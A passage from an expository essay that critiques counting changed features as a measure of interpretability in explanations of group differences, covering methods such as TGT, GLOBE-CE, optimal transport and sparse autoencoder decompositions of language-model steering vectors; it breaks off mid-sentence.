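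This example doesn't account for the very low correctness of Isomap on the housing data, where most points didn't reach the second group. The search may also be at fault. If the map is shaped like a horseshoe and the two groups lie near its ends, a small step along the horseshoe increases the straight-line distance from the first group to the second. TGT reduces that distance, so it may stop where it started even if a good translation exists. Testing the mean difference on the same maps would help to separate the limits of translations from those of the search.

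### Scaling each feature

As a compromise, Reijnaers and colleagues suggest multiplying each feature by its own factor and then adding an amount. This could produce explanations such as "if your monthly income had been twice as big". They didn't test the idea, but it accounts for the different spreads in the one-feature example, where the rule 3x + 4 removes the whole distance.

A reader now has to interpret two numbers per feature together. If the averages in that example were 10 and 14 instead of 0 and 4, the rule that matches the groups would be 3x − 16. Someone who reads the −16 like an entry in a translation would conclude that the feature is lower in the second group, although its average is 4 higher.

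The direction of the change can also differ between points. Under 3x + 4, a point at 1 rises by 6, a point at −2 stays where it is, and a point at −2.5 falls by 1. "The second group has more of this feature" is true of the averages, but it no longer describes what happens to every point. The explanation is also harder to reverse. For a translation, the reader only has to flip the sign, while the reverse of 3x + 4 is x/3 − 4/3.

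Multiplying each feature by a factor, without adding an amount, would bring the explanation back to one number per feature, but the result depends on where the feature's zero is. If the groups' averages are 10 and 14, multiplying the first group by 1.4 makes the averages equal and removes 87 per cent of the distance. If they are 0 and 4, no factor can move the first average, and the best one removes only 20 per cent of the distance. Doubling makes sense for an income, but much less sense for a feature that an analyst has standardised, because its zero is just the average of the dataset.

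### One direction with many sizes

*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) keeps the direction of the translation fixed and lets its size vary. Each input x becomes x + kδ, where δ is the same for everyone and k (here a size, not a number of features) is the smallest value that changes the model's decision about x. Suppose a bank has refused three people, who need to move 1, 2 and 9 units in the same direction to be accepted. A fixed translation that works for all three has to move everyone 9 units, while individual sizes average 4 units.

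The algorithm samples random directions, picks the one that changes the most decisions at a given cost, and then tries moving each person different distances along it. In tests with a neural network on credit-card default data, it changed 98.5 per cent of the unfavourable decisions at an average cost of 1.3. A fast version of AReS, the rule-based method mentioned earlier, changed 99.8 per cent at a cost of 4.2. For a tree-based model of credit risk, one direction changed only 58 per cent of decisions and three changed 80 per cent, so the number of directions is a further source of complexity.

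Ley and colleagues argue that people can interpret a range of sizes much more easily than a range of directions. They show the average translation with a chart of the sizes that individuals need. The chart only summarizes the full transformation, which contains a number for every person. If only one feature changes, individual sizes can turn any group into any other, so the name of the feature provides very little of the explanation.

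A single direction can represent several rules when a feature is categorical. A model typically receives a category with three possible values as three numbers, one of which is 1 and the others 0. Suppose δ is (0, 0.5, 1) on these numbers, and the largest number after the change determines the new category. People in the first category switch to the third once the size k exceeds 1, and people in the second switch once k exceeds 2. Increasing k can therefore add a rule without adding a feature. In an example with German credit data, the best direction changes three features and reaches 93.9 per cent of people, but Ley and colleagues need five rules to describe it, including three for bank account status.

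The extra information may be worth the effort. Ley and colleagues asked 24 people with a background in machine learning to judge whether a model made it harder for one group than for another to reverse an unfavorable decision. After they dropped participants who failed a comprehension question and equalized the group sizes, 8 people remained for each method. For the first model, 7 of the 8 who saw GLOBE-CE's explanations described the bias correctly, compared with none of the 8 who saw AReS's rules. For the second model, 4 of the GLOBE-CE group did so, and again none of the AReS group. Ley and colleagues attribute the first result to GLOBE-CE showing how many people each rule applies to. The study is very small and the two methods differ in several ways, but participants apparently needed information that a count of features doesn't cover.

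### A translation for each cluster

If subgroups differ in different ways, a single direction may not fit any of them. Kulinski and Inouye's k-cluster transport is meant for such cases. It pairs the old data with the new by optimal transport, clusters the pairs and computes the mean difference within each cluster. Clustering the two datasets separately could produce clusters that don't correspond, for instance one large and one small cluster in the old data and two equal ones in the new.

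Kulinski and Inouye apply the method to differences between men and women in 1994 US census data, using age, years of education and whether a person earned more than $50,000. The mean difference in the share of high earners is about 20 percentage points, with women lower. With four clusters, the largest gap is among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the share is nearly 100 per cent for men and 38 per cent for women. They suggest that a programme against inequality could focus on this group.

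A single mean difference and a set of separate shifts for four clusters may change the same three features, but the second explanation is much longer. The mean difference consists of three numbers. The four shifts consist of twelve, and a reader needs another twelve for the cluster centres, which determine who belongs to each cluster.

The reader also has to know that income was one of the features used to form the clusters, which is partly why nearly all the men in this cluster are high earners. Middle-aged men with the same education and lower incomes probably went into another cluster. The drop to 38 per cent therefore doesn't measure the income gap between all middle-aged men and women with degrees, which someone planning a programme would want to know. Kulinski and Inouye warn that the method produces clusters even when the data contain none, and that an operator might waste time looking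 for their meaning.

### A change for each point

Sparse optimal transport is the most flexible, since it can change each point by a different amount in each chosen feature. Kulinski and Inouye compare it with the mean difference on 443 benign and 239 malignant breast tumours, described by nine features. The mean difference explains half of the shift with four features and nearly 80 per cent with all nine, while optimal transport explains all of it with the same nine.

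Sometimes the resulting map has a short formula, such as 3x + 4 in the example with different spreads. In general it is a table that pairs points, and it has no entry for a tumour that wasn't in the data. An analyst who reads only the names of the changed features sees the same list in both cases.

*Monge, Bregman and Occam* (2023) introduces a version in which different points can change different features. It assigns a cost to each displacement z,

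h(z) = ½‖z‖² + τ(z),

where τ is a penalty that favours sparse displacements, such as a multiple γ of the l1 norm. With that choice, the solution shrinks every entry of a point's displacement by γ and sets entries smaller than γ to zero. If γ is 0.5, a displacement of (3, 0.4, −0.2) becomes (2.5, 0, 0), and one of (0.3, −2, 0.1) becomes (0, −1.5, 0).

Each of these points changes one feature, but together they change two. Kulinski and Inouye count a feature if the map moves any point along it, so the count here is 2. Across thousands of cells, the count could include almost every gene, even if no cell changes in more than five genes. The explanation could then be short for a single cell but very long for the group.

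The analyst also imposes the sparsity through the choice of cost. *Learning Elastic Costs to Shape Monge Displacements* (2023) illustrates how different costs produce different maps from the same underlying function, and notes that little is known about these costs beyond early experiments. A sparse map found this way is not in itself evidence that the groups differ in few features.

### Counting more than features

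An obvious alternative is to count all the numbers that a transformation needs. For the tumour data, with 443 points to move and all nine features changed, the counts would be:

| Kind of transformation | Numbers needed | General formula |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 9 | k |
| Factor and amount per feature | 18 | 2k |
| Translation for each of 4 clusters | 72 | c(k + d) |
| Each new value depends on all old ones | 90 | k² + k |
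| One direction, a size for each point | 451 | k − 1 + n |
| Optimal transport | 3,987 | nk |

Here k is the number of changed features, d the total number of features, c the number of clusters and n the number of points. The direction needs only k − 1 numbers because its length is arbitrary. Counting changed features would give 9 in every row.

The new count also has weaknesses. It ranks one direction with individual sizes as far less interpretable than a rule in which every feature depends on every other, but a chart of 443 sizes is probably much easier to read than 90 interlocking numbers. It also ignores any benefit from the additional numbers.

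Description length, an idea from information theory, accounts for both. It is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the number needed to describe the data given the explanation. In the one-feature example, replacing x + 4 with 3x + 4 adds a factor to the explanation but correctly predicts the spread of the second group, which saves about 4.2 bits for each of its members. If the factor takes 20 bits to state, 3x + 4 gives a shorter total description when the second group has at least five members.

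None of the work on transformations described above uses such a score. Kulinski and Inouye's partial ordering, for example, compares only maps of the same class. The nearest applications are in methods that describe groups without transforming them. *ExClus* (2021) clusters the points in a low-dimensional representation and describes each cluster by a few of the original features, weighing the information these features provide against a simple measure of how hard they are to interpret. *InfoClus* (Lai, Heiter and colleagues, 2025) develops the same approach, choosing the clusters and their descriptions together, and compares the results on single-cell data with a published manual analysis.

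An analyst could adapt this kind of score to transformations, but would have to choose how much weight to give complexity. Lai and colleagues leave that weight as an adjustable setting, which controls how finely the method divides the data. The number of bits may also be a poor measure of how hard a transformation is to understand. The rotation (a, b) → (−b, a) takes very few bits to write down, but a biologist would not know how to interpret one gene's new activity being minus another gene's old activity.

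## What the count ignores about the features

A translation that changes three features has a count of 3, whichever features they are and however far they move. In real data, many features vary together and some are hard to interpret, so a reader can learn much more from one translation than from another with the same count.

### A cause and its noisy copy

*Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* includes a test on artificial data, designed to show that a sparser explanation can also be a truer one. Plumb and colleagues generated 400 points with four features. Two of them, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus some noise, which produces four groups. x3 is pure noise, and x4 is a copy of x1 with a little more noise added. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, placed the points in a plane, where the four groups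 were clearly visible.

To get from Group 0 to Group 1, TGT changes x1 by −1.09 and leaves x4 unchanged, while the mean difference changes x1 by −1.02 and x4 by −1.03. The two translations are equally effective. Plumb and colleagues argue that x4 differs between the groups only because x1 does, so an explanation must include x1 but can omit x4. They conclude that TGT identifies the causal structure and the mean difference doesn't. If this held in general, it would be a strong argument for sparsity, because removing redundant features would leave the causes.

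The test can't support such a general claim. The values of x1 and x4 are nearly identical, and neither the network nor TGT has any information about which came first. TGT tends to choose the feature with the larger effect on r. In an optimally trained linear autoencoder, that would be x4 because it varies slightly more than x1, so a search for the smallest l1 norm would pick the copy instead of the cause. The network in the test gave the opposite result, possibly by chance.

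Plumb and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients, which divides a model's output among its input features, to the same data. It marked x1, x2 and x4 as significant, but not x3. They treat the inclusion of x4 as a sign that the method would struggle to find sparse explanations. But its inclusion also suggests that the network used x4, in which case TGT left out a feature that the network depends on.

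Changing x1 alone also produces points unlike any in the data. The size of the mismatch depends on whether the 0.05 in the noise for x4, which Plumb and colleagues write as N(0, 0.05), is a standard deviation or a variance. They don't say which, but it is more likely a standard deviation because they write the noise in x1 as N(0, 0.2). If 0.2 were a variance, about 13 per cent of the points would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint between 0 and 1, and the groups would hardly look distinct.

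With a standard deviation of 0.05, x1 and x4 rarely differ by more than 0.15 in the data. After TGT's translation they differ by about 1.09, which is nearly 22 standard deviations. If 0.05 is instead a variance, the gap is almost 5 standard deviations, and only about one in two thousand datasets of this size would contain such a point. The mean difference changes both features by almost the same amount, so the gap between them stays normal in the points it produces.

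Correctness doesn't reflect this problem because it depends only on where r maps the altered points. The network wasn't trained on such points, and intervening on x1 wouldn't produce them either, since x4 would also change. A reader who knows the causal structure can interpret the explanation as "x1 changes and x4 follows", but the score is computed from points where x4 didn't change.

The same difficulty affects most counterfactual explanations. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, note that researchers commonly assume that features are independent, which is rarely entirely true in practice. They also examine how an explanation depends on the features it leaves unchanged. If a bank tells an applicant to raise her savings by a certain amount, the advice works only if her other relevant circumstances stay the same.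 In their experiments, protecting an explanation against disturbances was harder and took more computation for the unchanged features than for the changed ones. An explanation that changes fewer features requires more of them to stay fixed, so one that changes a single retinal gene out of 13,166 holds the other 13,165 fixed.

### Short lists that miss the causes

Lu and colleagues tested ACE on simulated gene data with much more redundancy. They simulated 500 cells in five clusters and kept 220 genes. Of these, 20 were causal genes with large differences between clusters, and 100 were dependent genes, each a weighted sum of one to ten causal genes plus noise. The remaining 100 were noise genes, which didn't differ between clusters. They ranked the genes with ACE, TGT and five other methods. A list of genes scored well if it gave the cells the same nearest neighbours as all 220 genes did.

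ACE did considerably better than the other methods. With fewer than 20 genes, its lists scored better than the 20 causal genes together. Lu and colleagues attribute this to dependent genes that are more informative than individual causal genes. That makes sense, since a gene that sums up ten causes carries some information about all of them. But it undermines the argument from the four-variable test, because replacing several causes with one of their effects can make a short list more informative.

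The scoring may exaggerate the advantage of dependent genes, because they make up 100 of the 220 genes that determine the correct neighbours. Another 100 are noise genes, so including some noise could also help a list match those neighbours. Lu and colleagues also made a second version of the data with missing readings and batch effects, which are differences caused by how a laboratory handled the cells. On this version, ACE lost its lead and only matched SHAP and SmoothGrad, another general attribution method.

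Zhou, Du and Chaterji (2022), in *Kratos*, counted which kinds of genes ended up on the lists. Their method, also called Kratos, uses almost the same search as ACE but applies it to a network trained to predict known cell types. They simulated 20 causal, 20 dependent and 100 noise genes, and took the top 20 genes for each of five clusters. The averages per cluster, with the result of choosing at random for comparison, are:

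| Method | Causal | Dependent | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kratos | 9.0 | 10.8 | 0.2 |
| ACE | 8.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Random choice | 2.9 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

Every list has the same number of genes, 20. Kratos and ACE do far better than chance, but on average fewer than half of their genes are causal. Twenty causal genes per list may be too much to expect, because a gene counts as causal if it separates any two clusters, even if it is irrelevant to the cluster in question. A more serious problem is that about a quarter of the genes in ACE's list are noise genes, which have nothing to do with the clusters.

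This result also casts doubt on one of ACE's apparent strengths. In real immune cells, ACE's top-ranked genes correlate little with each other, and Lu and colleagues present this low redundancy as an advantage. Zhou and colleagues suggest that ACE may achieve it by selecting noise genes. Low redundancy, like sparsity, is easy to measure, but a method can score well on it by picking irrelevant features.

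With real cells, nobody knows which genes are noise, so researchers often test whether a classifier can recognise a cell type from the listed genes alone. On the immune cells, Zhou and colleagues report that classifiers using the top 1 per cent of genes did 3.31 per cent better with Kratos than with ACE, and 5.62 per cent better than with TGT.

But a list can pass this check without containing the causes. In *MarkerMap*, Sarwar, Gregory and colleagues (2022) chose 50 genes at random and still correctly identified the type of just over 80 per cent of the cells in a dataset of umbilical cord blood. The best method they tested reached 94 per cent. They attribute the success of random genes to the strong correlation between features in biological data. If random lists work this well, many different lists of 50 genes must work, so a list's success is weak evidence that its genes cause the differences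 between the cell types.

### Explanations that describe impossible cases

*Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) describes a 21-year-old with three years of credit history who is refused a loan. One possible explanation is that 15 years of credit history would have changed the decision. This explanation changes only one feature and may be true of the model, but a 21-year-old with 15 years of credit history would have started borrowing at age six.

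Sun and colleagues measured how often sparse explanations have this problem. They applied several methods to a simple linear classifier on seven datasets and recorded how many features each method changed. They also fitted a statistical model to the class the altered cases were supposed to join and computed their log-likelihood under it, with higher values meaning more plausible cases.

Growing Spheres searches outwards from the original case until the classifier's answer changes, and DiCE is the method from the earlier benchmark that looks for several different counterfactuals. Sun and colleagues' own approach, the Sparse Explanation Value or SEV, replaces as few features as possible with typical values from the other class. One version takes these values from the average member of that class, and another from the centre of a nearby cluster within it. The results for data on income (Adult),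 loans (German Credit) and reoffending (COMPAS) were:

| Method | Adult: features changed | Log-likelihood | German Credit: features changed | Log-likelihood | COMPAS: features changed | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 14 | 345 | 20 | 52 | 7 | 10.5 |
| DiCE | 2.19 | −24,752 | 2.76 | −53,909 | 3.20 | −6.7 |
| SEV, class average | 1.18 | −24,752 | 1.51 | −124,914 | 1.22 | 14.7 |
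| SEV, nearby cluster | 1.34 | 157 | 1.17 | 50 | 1.19 | 14.4 |

On the Adult data, DiCE changes about two features and produces very unlikely people, while Growing Spheres changes all 14 and produces likely ones. The Adult values for DiCE and the first version of SEV are identical, including the margin of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake. The pattern for DiCE doesn't depend on that entry, because it recurs on German Credit and on a dataset of diabetes patients. On the diabetes data, DiCE changes 2.76 features and the people it produces have a log-likelihood of −74,297, compared with 320 for Growing Spheres.

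The huge negative numbers shouldn't be taken literally, and the order of the methods is more informative than the size of the gaps between them. These numbers occur only on datasets with many categorical features, which Sun and colleagues convert into columns of zeros and ones. This turns Adult's 14 features into 107 columns. If a column is 0 for nearly everyone in some part of the data, the statistical model probably treats a 1 there as almost impossible, even if such a person is merely unusual.

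The table also shows that a sparse explanation can be plausible. On German Credit, SEV with a nearby cluster changes the fewest features of the four methods and is almost as plausible as Growing Spheres. On COMPAS, both versions of SEV are sparser and more plausible than the other two methods. But the count alone is not enough to identify an implausible explanation. The two versions of SEV change a similar number of features on German Credit, and only one describes realistic applicants.

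Plausibility alone isn't enough either. On the diabetes data, Growing Spheres changes all 33 features, and the largest change to a numerical feature averages only 0.01. The altered patient is plausible because he is almost identical to the original, but a doctor couldn't learn from a list of 33 imperceptible changes why the model changed its prediction.

### Changes that fool the model

Changes like these resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to change a model's answer without changing anything relevant. The best-known kind alters many pixels of an image too slightly for a person to notice. But an adversarial change can also be as sparse as possible, since altering one pixel is sometimes enough to change an image classifier's answer. Raising the activity of a single gene, ICAM1, made one cell-type classifier label a cluster of naive B cells, which are immune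 cells, as endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. This shows how heavily the classifier relies on one gene, but it doesn't explain how the two kinds of cell differ.

Lu and colleagues adapted ACE's search from research on attacking classifiers, and describe this as putting a malicious technique to constructive use. In both uses, the algorithm looks for a small change to the input that changes the output, and this goal doesn't distinguish meaningful changes from adversarial ones.

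Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be technically true of the model, as measured by a proxy for interpretability, and still fail to capture any meaningful pattern. They say they designed TGT to prevent adversarial changes by requiring its explanations to be symmetric and transitive across all groups. This approach has some merit, because a change that exploits a peculiarity of one pair of groups is unlikely to fit with the explanations for all the other pairs.

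However, consistency can't rule out a change that exploits the same weakness everywhere. Suppose the data have two features, a and b, and b is 0 for every point. The representation is r(a, b) = a + 2b. Training may never correct the weight of 2, because b never varies and the weight has no effect on the training data. Three groups have averages of 0, 10 and 20 in feature a. The translations with the smallest l1 norm, and the mean differences, are:

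| Translation | Smallest l1 norm | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 to Group 1 | (0, 5) | (10, 0) |
| Group 1 to Group 2 | (0, 5) | (10, 0) |
| Group 0 to Group 2 | (0, 10) | (20, 0) |

The translations with the smallest l1 norm are symmetric and transitive, change one feature each, and move every group's average exactly onto its target. But they attribute the differences to b, a feature in which the groups don't differ. The mean difference also changes one feature, and it attributes the differences to the right one. TGT computes each translation by subtracting one vector from another, so its translations would be symmetric and transitive whatever the vectors contained.

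An analyst can catch this kind of error by comparing each entry of δ with the actual difference between the groups in that feature. Here the translation changes b by 5, but the groups don't differ in b. In the four-variable test, TGT changed x1 by −1.09 and the groups differed by −1.02, so the explanation would pass this check.

Plumb and colleagues have better evidence than the argument from consistency. They took a group of points from each of their three small datasets, copied it, shifted the copy along one or two features with a little random variation, and added it to the data. TGT then had to explain the difference between the original and the copy. The planted changes, apparently in rescaled units, were:

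| Dataset | Planted change |
|---|---|
| Iris | Sepal width −0.4 |
| Boston Housing | Land zoned for large lots +0.9, tax rate −0.5 |
| Heart Disease | Resting electrocardiogram result −0.9, exercise-induced angina +0.6 |

TGT identified the right features and roughly the right amounts, including when they retrained the representation on the enlarged dataset. They attribute the errors in the amounts to the l1 penalty. The explanations of the differences between the original groups stayed similar, though retraining added some noise. If the networks had responded strongly to an irrelevant feature, as in the example with b, TGT would probably have selected it instead of the planted features, so the test is some evidence that this did not happen on these datasets.

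The conditions were favourable, though. Each planted change was a translation of one or two features, which is the kind of change TGT is designed to find. Plumb and colleagues also chose changes that made the copy appear as a separate group, because they wouldn't expect TGT to explain a difference that r doesn't show. The mean difference would also have passed the test. The copy differs from the original only by the planted shift, so subtracting the averages recovers that shift almost exactly, without the errors that the l1 penalty introduces. The datasets also had so few features that they offered far fewer opportunities for adversarial changes than one with 13,166 genes.

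### How far each feature moves

In the four-variable test, TGT's full explanation for Groups 0 and 1 changes x1 by −1.09, x2 by 0.01 and x3 by 0.03. Its count is therefore 3, although almost anyone would describe it as a change in one feature. Keeping only the k largest entries removes such tiny changes, but then the analyst's choice of k determines the count.

Entropy and the Gini index avoid the problem by measuring how concentrated the changes are. For entropy, each feature's share of the total change is pᵢ = |δᵢ| / ‖δ‖₁, and

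H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where features with a share of zero contribute nothing. The value of e^H can be read as an effective number of changed features. It is exactly k if k features change equally, and close to 1 if a single feature accounts for nearly all of the change.

The Gini index is best known as a measure of income inequality. For d features, with the absolute changes sorted from smallest to largest and written s₁ to s_d, it is

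G = Σᵢ (2i − d − 1) sᵢ / (d ‖δ‖₁).

It is 0 if all features change equally and (d − 1)/d if only one changes, which is 0.75 for four features. A higher Gini index therefore means a sparser explanation. Applied to the translations in the four-variable test, the measures give:

| Explanation | Changes to x1, x2, x3, x4 | Count | Effective number | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, TGT | −1.09, 0.01, 0.03, 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
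| 0 to 1, mean difference | −1.02, 0.04, 0.01, −1.03 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.48 |
| 0 to 3, TGT | −0.99, 0.71, 0, 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
| 0 to 3, mean difference | −1.02, 1.03, −0.01, −1.03 | 4 | 3.1 | 0.25 |

TGT's explanation for Groups 0 and 3 is simpler by the count than its explanation for Groups 0 and 1. Entropy and the Gini index give the opposite order, which matches how the data were made, because Groups 0 and 1 differ in one causal feature and Groups 0 and 3 differ in two.

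Both measures of concentration depend on the features' units, as the l1 norm does. They also ignore the total size of the change, because multiplying every entry of δ by ten leaves the shares unchanged. In Sun and colleagues' results for Adult, SEV with the class average changes 1.18 features on average, and SEV with a nearby cluster changes 1.34. But the largest change to a numerical feature averages 22.62 with the class average and 2.86 with a nearby cluster. The version with far larger changes therefore scores slightly better on the count, and measures of concentration would do little to correct this because most explanations change only one feature. The unit of these changes is uncertain. Sun and colleagues describe the data as standardised, but no sizeable share of a population can be 22 standard deviations from the average.

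Virgolin and Fracaros include size and number in one objective. For an original case x and an altered case z, they minimise

‖z − x‖₁ + λ‖z − x‖₀.

Changing one more feature is worthwhile only if it reduces the total change by more than λ, the penalty for each feature changed. This makes the trade-off between the number of features changed and the total change explicit, but someone has to choose λ. Impossible changes, such as making someone younger, are also excluded.

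### A feature that few readers can interpret

The Boston Housing explanations show that a short list of moderate changes can still be hard to understand. Plumb and colleagues discuss two of these explanations, each with five changed features. Houses in Group 2 are much more expensive than houses in Group 0. To get from Group 0 to Group 2, TGT increases a variable called B and the share of land zoned for large lots, and reduces the tax rate and access to radial highways. Plumb and colleagues interpret this as the difference between a city and a suburb. Groups 3 and 5 have similar prices, and the main changes between them are a move onto the Charles River and a decrease in B.

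The variable B is 1000(s − 0.63)², where s is the share of Black residents in a town. Plumb and colleagues note that its meaning depends on a measurement that the dataset doesn't include. That measurement is s, because squaring hides whether s is above or below 0.63. For example, a value of 100 could mean a share of 31 per cent or 95 per cent. Above 136.9 only one share is possible, and the maximum of 396.9 means that a town has no Black residents.

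A translation makes the problem worse because it contains only the change in B, not the starting value. Lowering B by 50 from its maximum means the share rises from 0 to about 4 per cent. Lowering it by 50 from 100 means the share either rises from 31 to 41 per cent or falls from 95 to 85 per cent. B still counts as one feature, just as the tax rate does.

When Plumb and colleagues summarise these results in the main text, they mention the suburbs and the river but leave out B. The omission is understandable, since the other changes are much easier to put into words, but a reader of the summary doesn't learn that the explanations involve the racial make-up of the towns.

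### Stories that fit either way

People can usually find an interpretation for a short list of features, and it may seem convincing even when it is wrong. For example, Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the identity of CD4 T cells may come from inhibiting specific genes, because most of ACE's 18 genes for these cells are less active in them. They may be right, but if ACE selected noise genes as often here as in the Kratos simulation, four or five of the 18 would be irrelevant, and readers could not tell which from the list.

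Plumb and colleagues provide a clearer case with the Heart Disease dataset, where they compare three large groups of patients that they describe as having moderate, low and high risk according to the diagnoses in the dataset. To move from the moderate-risk group to the low-risk group, TGT moderately decreases chest pain and adds exercise-induced angina. They conclude that angina, rather than heart disease, explains the low-risk patients' symptoms. The main difference between the moderate-risk and high-risk groups is that the first consists of men and the second of women. Plumb and colleagues consider this consistent with heart disease being the leading cause of death in women.

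Both interpretations are medically odd. Angina is chest pain that occurs when too little blood reaches the heart muscle. Coronary heart disease is its usual cause, so angina is hardly an alternative to heart disease. Heart disease kills more women than any other cause, but it is also a leading cause of death in men, so this doesn't imply that women have a higher risk than men.

The likely explanation is that the diagnoses were reversed. In Plumb and colleagues' table of the groups, 164 patients have heart disease and 138 do not. The dataset's official page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988), defines a diagnosis of 0 as no disease and values from 1 to 4 as disease. Hugging Face's *heart disease.names*, a copy of the original documentation, lists 164 patients with a value of 0 and 139 with values from 1 to 4. The paper's totals therefore match the official ones with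 the labels swapped, apart from one missing patient.

A version of the data with reversed diagnoses was in circulation at the time. Burleigh (2020) examined a copy on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, and noticed that many factors that should go with heart disease seemed to go with its absence. The first patient in that copy is a 63-year-old man with a diagnosis of 1. JNTUH's *Heart Disease uci*, a notebook that displays the records with their categories written out, shows a man with the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and a diagnosis of 0. Plumb and colleagues cite UCI as their source, so it is an inference that they used a reversed copy, but the totals are hard to explain otherwise. Correcting the diagnoses changes the groups as follows:

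| Group | Share with heart disease in the paper | Share with the diagnoses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 of 108 (57%) | 46 of 108 (43%) |
| 3 | 14 of 66 (21%) | 52 of 66 (79%) |
| 6 | 59 of 67 (88%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

Group 3 is now the high-risk group, and its additional exercise-induced angina is expected in patients with heart disease. Group 6, the women, is now the low-risk group, which is consistent with the fact that women tend to develop coronary disease later than men.

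The "decrease in chest pain" also needs correcting, because the feature is a category with values such as "typical angina" and "asymptomatic". The 63-year-old man has typical angina, which is coded as 3 in the Kaggle copy. A lower code means a different category, not necessarily less pain.

TGT's translations, and their correctness, coverage and sparsity, are the same under both readings, because neither the representation nor the search uses the diagnoses. But a doctor would draw opposite conclusions from the two readings about which patients are at risk. Plumb and colleagues cite their explanations' agreement with domain knowledge as evidence that TGT finds real patterns. The corrected explanations agree with medical knowledge better than the original ones did, but the original ones also seemed to agree, which suggests that almost any short list would have passed. A harder test would be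 to have experts write down the differences they expect before they see the list.

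## Counting changed features inside language models

Genes and words have meanings that don't depend on any model, so a reader of a translation at least knows what each entry refers to. Researchers also compare groups inside language models, where the entries have no meaning independent of the model.

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long vector for each. Every layer of the model reads this vector and adds to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream and call its value at a particular layer an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, an activation has 2,304 entries. Texts with something in common tend to have activations near each other, so activation space has regions and groups, like a map of cells.

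Let a₊ be the average activation on texts that show some behaviour, and a₋ the average on texts that don't. The mean difference is v = a₊ − a₋. Researchers use it to change what the model writes, by replacing each activation h with

h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A vector with this use is a steering vector. The formula is a translation, with the activation in place of the input x and the later layers of the model in place of r. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, made such a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They gave Gemma 2 2B 340 multiple-choice questions, each once with the corrigible answer and once with the other answer. They then subtracted the second activation from the first and averaged the results.

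### The count depends on the axes

Almost every entry of such a vector is nonzero, so its l0 count is about 2,304 whatever the behaviour. The count therefore doesn't show how complicated the difference between the texts is, and nobody knows what the individual entries mean.

The number of features a translation changes depends on the choice of axes. For example, the translation (1, 1) changes two features, but if we turn the axes by 45 degrees so that the first one points along (1, 1), it becomes (1.41, 0) and changes only one. The same turn makes (1, 0), which changes one feature, into (0.71, −0.71), which changes two. The l1 norm also depends on the axes, but the ordinary length of the vector does not.

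Biologists have no reason to rotate the axes of retinal cell data, because they measure individual genes rather than mixtures of genes. There is much less reason to prefer one set of axes in a language model's residual stream. In principle, someone could rotate every activation and undo the rotation before each layer uses the activation, and the model would produce the same text.

Any translation is 1-sparse if its own direction is one of the axes. For example, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that steer language models, includes a dictionary of mean differences with one vector for each of about 16,000 concepts. Adding one of these vectors changes about 2,304 entries in the coordinates of Gemma 2 2B, but only one in the coordinates of the dictionary.

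A count of 1 is uninformative if the analyst gets it by naming a feature after the difference to be explained. "These texts differ by the corrigibility vector" only restates that they differ in corrigibility. The count is informative if the features existed before the comparison and the reader understands each of them without it. In the earlier experiment with badly drawn digits, counting one stroke instead of dozens of pixels was reasonable because people already know what a stroke is.

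### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders are the most popular source of ready-made features for language models. They are based on the assumption that a model uses far more concepts than an activation has dimensions. On this view, each concept has its own direction, the directions overlap slightly, and any one token involves only a few concepts. Researchers call this superposition.

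The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation h in two steps:

f(h) = σ(W h + b)

ĥ = f₁(h)w₁ + f₂(h)w₂ + … + b′

In the first step, the encoder computes a number fᵢ(h) for every feature. The function σ replaces negative numbers, and in some versions small positive ones, with zero. In the second step, the decoder adds up the learned directions wᵢ, weighted by these numbers. Training minimises

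‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f(h)‖₀,

or a similar formula with the l1 norm, so the network learns to reproduce activations from few features. The number of features can be enormous. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

Training doesn't produce any labels. Usually, a second language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". With these descriptions, an analyst can try to write a steering vector as a short weighted sum,

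v ≈ c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₖwₖ.

The weights c now do the job of δ, and the explanation is k-sparse.

Because there are more directions than dimensions, the same vector can be written as many different sums. Compressed sensing addresses the problem of finding the sum with the fewest terms. Suppose the learned directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Then (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, or 1.41 times the third. A dictionary without the third direction needs two features to represent (1, 1). Fixing the dictionary in advance prevents an analyst from choosing the axes to suit the answer, but the count still depends on which directions training found.

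The number of changed features depends partly on the autoencoder's design. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common designs make different assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, assumes that concepts differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions. In tests ranging from artificial data to real activations, each design missed concepts that broke its assumptions. Two analysts using different autoencoders could therefore explain the same two groups differently, even if both explanations are short and accurately labelled.

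Some differences may have no short description in any such dictionary. Hindupur and colleagues mention that models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Moving one day later is therefore a rotation, like the one between two arcs in the earlier example, and it shifts each day in a different direction.

### Why the encoder misreads a difference

The obvious way to find the weights c is to feed v to the encoder as if it were an activation. According to Mayne and colleagues, earlier attempts to do this produced some features that looked irrelevant to the behaviour, and the vector rebuilt from the features often no longer steered the model.

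Mayne and colleagues found two reasons for this. They encoded the corrigibility vector, and then a vector of zeros, which should have no active features. Four of the five most active features were the same:

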